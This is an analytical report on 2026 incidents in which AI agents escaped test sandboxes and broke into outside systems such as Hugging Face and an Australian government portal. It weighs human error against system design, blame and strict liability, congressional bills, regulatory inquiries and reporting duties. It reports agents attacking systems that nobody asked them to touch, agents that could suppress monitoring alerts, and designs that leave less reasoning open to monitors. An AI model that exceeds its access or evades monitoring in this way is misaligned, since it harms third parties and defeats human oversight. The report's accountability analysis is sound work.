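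AISI made an organisational error of its own. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. The announcement was a public warning about a similar hazard, but there is no evidence that anyone at AISI considered and dismissed it, so it would be premature to accuse the institute of hubris. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. Monitoring designed for the experiment might have let them do so days earlier.

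### What each change would have prevented

One way to sort the causes is to ask what would have happened if a single thing had been different.

| Change | Kind of cause | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the isolation as intended | Human error | No breach | No effect, since access was deliberate |
| Engineers test every connection before a run | System design | Probably no breach | No effect |
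| A monitor can stop a run in progress | System design | Probably shorter or fewer breaches | Probably fewer actions |
| The model can abandon an impossible task | System design | Probably no breach by the research model | Perhaps fewer actions |
| The model stops when a target looks real | Model's conduct | Less damage, but some systems already entered | Probably few of the actions |

The first row supports Lahav, because one or a few correct settings would have kept every model inside Irregular's tests. But someone will eventually choose a wrong setting, and the next two rows describe ordinary precautions that would have made that mistake much less serious. "System design" is therefore the more useful finding for preventing a repeat. The last row describes a separate problem, which matters most when a test needs internet access or the other protections fail.

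Most of the evidence that would settle the remaining questions is private. Irregular has not disclosed which setting was wrong, who was responsible for checking it, or whether the same fault caused the breaches in January, April and May. Neither Irregular nor its customers have published what they agreed about internet access, which is also relevant to liability. Meta does not seem to have published the results of its investigation, and Google has not released transcripts that would show how far Gemini went before it stopped. In August, Irregular said that its audit was still under way and promised a paper on safer testing.

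## Who is held to account after an AI research incident

The break-ins of 2026 have led to a lawsuit, several official inquiries and several bills in the US Congress, but by early December no court or regulator had announced a ruling on who was responsible. Blame could fall on the engineer who chose a setting or dismissed an alert, the manager who approved or restarted a test, the company that owned the model, the supplier that built the test, or the model itself.

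### What blame could achieve

A company can dismiss an engineer within days, and colleagues may then take more care over the same step. But if a replacement would have read the alert the same way, the risk remains and the company has lost the person who knew most about the event. Blaming a manager can change more, because managers set deadlines, decide how many people watch a run and choose when to restart one. OpenAI decided to resume testing on 7 July, for example, but has not published who made that decision.

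A company can pay victims far more than an engineer could, and claimants don't need to find out which employee made the mistake. But shareholders bear the cost, while the people who made the decision may lose nothing. Blaming a supplier such as Irregular could push testers to prove that a network is closed before they start. However, a laboratory that could pass all its liability to a firm of about 50 people would have less reason to check the firm's work, and the firm might be unable to pay victims.

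A model has no money or career to lose. Retraining it or switching it off is a repair, and sometimes a good one, but doing so can also make evidence unavailable, as happened to METR with OpenAI's research model.

Criminal law fits these incidents poorly. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires an intent to access a computer without permission. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, points out that in many of the reported cases no human had asked for a break-in. In those cases no person had the intent the statute requires, because the model carried out the break-in unasked.

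### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. Three Mile Island was one of her cases.

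In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

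Vasquez was partly at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked one person to spend hours watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people do that badly. Federal accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight and safety culture only as contributing factors.

In the AI incidents of 2026, the people closest to the events were OpenAI's on-call staff and whoever at Irregular left the connections open. Elish's idea of the crumple zone only partly fits the on-call staff. They had control, because they could have stopped the run, but they probably hadn't heard the news from May that would have given them a reason to. Neither company has publicly named an engineer, so for now the crumple zone is a risk rather than something that has happened.

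A company can also draw attention away from its own choices by blaming a misaligned model. The Princeton researchers made this objection in September, and people with quite different politics have since made similar ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who wants regulators to use existing laws before Congress writes new ones, told a House committee on 2 December that people had "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed what he called "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" when he sued OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

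Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, went further, claiming that the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson does not need the claim to hold companies responsible, because a company chose to run the agents and can answer for that choice however independently they behaved.

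OpenAI replied to the California lawsuit that it had been singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. This in effect applies the substitution test to a whole company, with the same risk of excusing a shared bad habit. American courts rejected this defence in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. The owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm argued that few tugs carried a working radio to receive weather reports. The appeal court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

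### The inquiries so far

In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published its answers. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing at which METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to disclose more about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). At the House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations starting in January.

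The FTC, which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. In mid-October it served formal demands for information on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing and privacy as well as safety incidents, Infobae reports. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

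Iowa leads a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the hack, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California has gone furthest, with Attorney General Bonta opening a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice stated in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that companies have a legal duty to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

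Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, which would cost OpenAI $200,000 at one violation each. If the court instead counted one violation for each customer who had read a misleading promise, and there were a million such customers, the total would be $2.5 billion.

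Bonta called the attack "predictable" in a statement quoted by CBS News, a claim that hindsight bias makes easy to believe. He notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but those warnings were general. The sightings of 26 May and 27 June are much better evidence that the attack was predictable. His claim that the cause was a culture of putting growth before safety needs similarly specific evidence, such as a dated decision in which somebody weighed growth against safety.

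These inquiries are meant to determine whether OpenAI deceived consumers, endangered the public or needs new rules. None is mainly meant to find out why competent people let the tests go on, and each will tend to stop once it has enough evidence for its purpose.

### The case for investigating without blame

Some of the most important evidence exists only in people's memories. Investigators can subpoena the alert of 27 June, but not what the responder thought it meant, or whether a colleague had mentioned the message board in passing. A responder who did know about the May sighting has a strong reason to keep quiet if the answer could lead to dismissal or support a prosecution. Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that people report far more when the law protects them, although the same legal change also made reporting compulsory.

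Blame-free investigation also handles near misses better. Nobody sues over a failed attack, so litigation would not have revealed the May sighting. An investigator who promptly published the case without naming anyone could have warned other laboratories while it was still only a sighting.

Two bills in Congress would each set up a board for this purpose. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Their bill would put its board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks.

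| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Legal fault | The board assigns none | The board assigns none |
| Getting evidence | Power to subpoena witnesses | Rules on access to information |
| Near misses | Board investigates them and takes voluntary, anonymised reports | No stated scheme |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
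| Opening an investigation | Aimed at major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Majority vote under published criteria |

Neither board would assign legal fault, so they would differ mainly in how they get evidence. Johnson (2026) writes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Markey wants to address companies' control over outside inquiries such as METR's. Even without OpenAI's agreement, a board with subpoena power could ask why the company restarted the tests on 7 July.

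The United States has tried a review board without that power. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board published a highly critical report on Microsoft in 2024, which shows that voluntary cooperation can sometimes be enough. But the board existed only by executive order, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025, during another investigation. Fixed terms and Senate confirmation for members would make such a dismissal harder. A board inside CISA would also have trouble criticising the agency.

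Accounts differ on how far the ROOT CAUSE Act would protect witnesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that reviews under the act would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a stronger protection, under which nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. If the first account is right, a claimant's lawyer could still quote the board's report in court, even if the board had declined to blame a manager.

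Markey's scheme for anonymised near-miss reports, which ExecutiveGov says would be open to organisations and individuals, has a different weakness. Anonymity works well in a large industry, but only a few companies run thousands of agents at once, so a useful description of a near miss involving that many agents would often identify the company. It is also unclear whether either board would have taken the Hugging Face case. Markey's would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and a website that hosts AI models might count as neither.

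### The case for strict liability

An investigation without blame does not compensate the victim. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim can recover damages by proving that the company failed to take reasonable care, but the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove this failure. It applies to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

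Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to run a test at all. Suppose a laboratory values a test at $300,000 and, even with every reasonable precaution, the test has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $50 million. The expected harm is $500,000. Under negligence law, a careful laboratory owes nothing and runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $200,000 by running the test, so it will look for a safer method or drop the test. If the test were worth $2 million, the laboratory would run it and pay any victims.

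At the time of the Tokaimura accident, Japanese law already made nuclear operators strictly liable, and JCO paid about 15 billion yen on roughly 7,000 claims from local people and businesses. The criminal court, which had to establish negligence, fined the company 1 million yen.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued for this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He added that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

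A court is unlikely to apply strict liability to a cyber test. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the rule, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Copying credentials and source code is not physical harm in the ordinary sense. Because of the reasonable care condition, OpenAI would support a strict liability claim against itself if it argued that nobody could have contained its agents. Critics who blamed ordinary engineering mistakes would be arguing for negligence instead, since ordinary care would have been enough.

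Lawmakers use the word "liability" for several of these standards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley supports the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", which is strict liability. But the bill he outlined would make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Chilson proposes that the law require operators to take reasonable care, a standard between the two. For the advice of 27 June, a claimant under Hawley's outline would probably have to show that OpenAI knew of a serious danger and disregarded it. Under Chilson's proposal, it would be enough to show that a reasonable company would have stopped the run. Under strict liability, the claimant would only have to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

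The best objection to strict liability is that these were safety tests. Laboratories run them partly to find out what a criminal could do with a model, and the public benefits from knowing. A laboratory that has to pay for all the damage from an accident, but gets only some of the benefit of what it learns, may test too little. It would also have less reason to search its own records, as Anthropic did, if it had to pay compensation for every break-in it found. Strict liability would therefore need a duty to keep records and report incidents, with a penalty for concealment larger than the compensation.

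### Doing both

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find their causes, while regulators, prosecutors and courts deal with penalties and compensation. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, but courts can still consider the underlying facts.

Under a similar division for AI, a review board could interview OpenAI's responders in confidence, while a state attorney general could separately subpoena logs, alerts and dated messages from the company. Strict liability would make this separation easier to maintain, because victims would not have to prove carelessness and so would not need the responders' interviews.

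The two jobs could also conflict in interviews. Suppose a manager tells the board that he had read a message about the May sighting before he approved the restart. That admission could turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness. If the board passes it to a prosecutor, the next manager will refuse to answer questions, either himself or through a lawyer. If the board withholds it, a reckless person may escape punishment, though the prosecutor can still look for the message he read. Under a sensible rule, the board would pass on records that existed before the investigation but withhold what people said during it, except in cases of sabotage.

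Published findings create legal risk for a company even when no court can admit them, because an opposing lawyer can use them to decide which documents to demand. Evidence that a company volunteers has no protection. The California complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure, in early October, that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it would have been safer to publish less. Granting immunity for anything a company publishes would be worse, because the company could then protect a damaging fact by putting it in a report.

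Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation also includes METR. METR is a private organisation, so no rule like the one in aviation covers what OpenAI's researchers told it. The public record does not show whether the FTC has asked for notes of those conversations, but anyone METR wants to interview next year will have to consider that the FTC might ask for notes of theirs.

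### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had contracted to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt denies leaking to the press.

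The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni calls the stated grounds "pretextual".

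OpenAI says that all three repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the sole reason for dismissal, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons.

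Several facts that would help to settle the dispute are not public, including what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, which written rules they broke, and whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for not disclosing them, such as employment law or the secrecy of the designs. The Princeton researchers described the three as dismissed after raising alarms, which is the right order of events but does not establish the motive. The concerns reported so far were about METR's access and model designs that would be harder to monitor, not about the test sandbox before July, so they add little to the charge of hubris over the incident.

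If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside investigation, and others will avoid helping the next one. If OpenAI is right, colleagues could still avoid helping, because they saw METR's main contact lose his job and do not know what he did wrong. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but their fear would be reasonable in either case.

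The company also has a fair complaint about disappearing messages. Korbak calls them ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and an equally competent researcher might well have used them. But disappearing messages about an accident investigation destroy records that a later investigator may need. A written rule on approved channels and permitted subjects would protect both sides. Anthropic has since told its employees to share information with METR, except for listed categories such as model architectures.

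The law gives limited protection to AI researchers who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private investigators such as METR among the recipients.

### What records an investigator needs

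In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a method for these investigations a year before they were needed. The method sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive factors are faults in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. At Hugging Face, the training for persistence was a system factor, the impossible tasks and the message board were contextual factors, and the belief that there was a second check was a cognitive factor.

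Telling these apart requires records that companies rarely publish. The framework asks developers and the organisations that use agents to keep activity logs (including the agent's prompts and written reasoning), system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to make them available to investigators on request. Access to the system itself, which METR lacked with the research model, would also help.

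Models' written reasoning may become harder to get, because the design changes that the dismissed researchers opposed would let models think for longer while writing down less of their thinking. Anthropic's experiments showed that written reasoning can mislead, but OpenAI and METR both relied on it to work out what the agents were trying to do.

The framework is mainly about the agent. An investigator of the events of 27 June would also need the alert tickets, the shift notes and a list of who had heard about the May sighting, because a company could keep perfect logs of 1,200 agents without recording why somebody let them continue.

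### Duties to report, and the notice to Australia

Most of the reporting duties now in force do not require a company to explain why an incident happened.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not required |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Without undue delay | Not spelled out, but the accompanying code asks for one |
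| US federal task force order | Reported in November | Immediately | None reported |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | 7 days | None stated |

A California report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted. The federal bill is broader in some respects. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, it would cover models that try to evade human oversight, and developers would provide further details after a first report.

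Europe comes closest to requiring AI developers to explain incidents. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. A first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. By contrast, American law requires nuclear power station operators to report the known cause of each equipment failure or staff error in a reportable event, usually within 60 days.

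OpenAI's notice to Australia shows a further gap. In June OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme. The company learned of this in August. Johnson, citing the BBC, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox.

The delay was therefore between 10 and 40 days. That would have missed a seven-day limit, and also a 15-day limit if OpenAI learned of the breach before 26 August. The company was reviewing a large number of runs and may have needed some of that time to confirm what the agents had done, but it could have sent a short warning first. The agents are not to blame for how the breach was reported, because people at OpenAI decided when to send the notice and where.

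A deadline might not have helped Australia anyway. California's act sends reports to the state's emergency office, the European code sends them to EU authorities, and the federal bill would send them to the US Department of Commerce. None of these duties is mainly meant to notify the owner of the system the agents entered.
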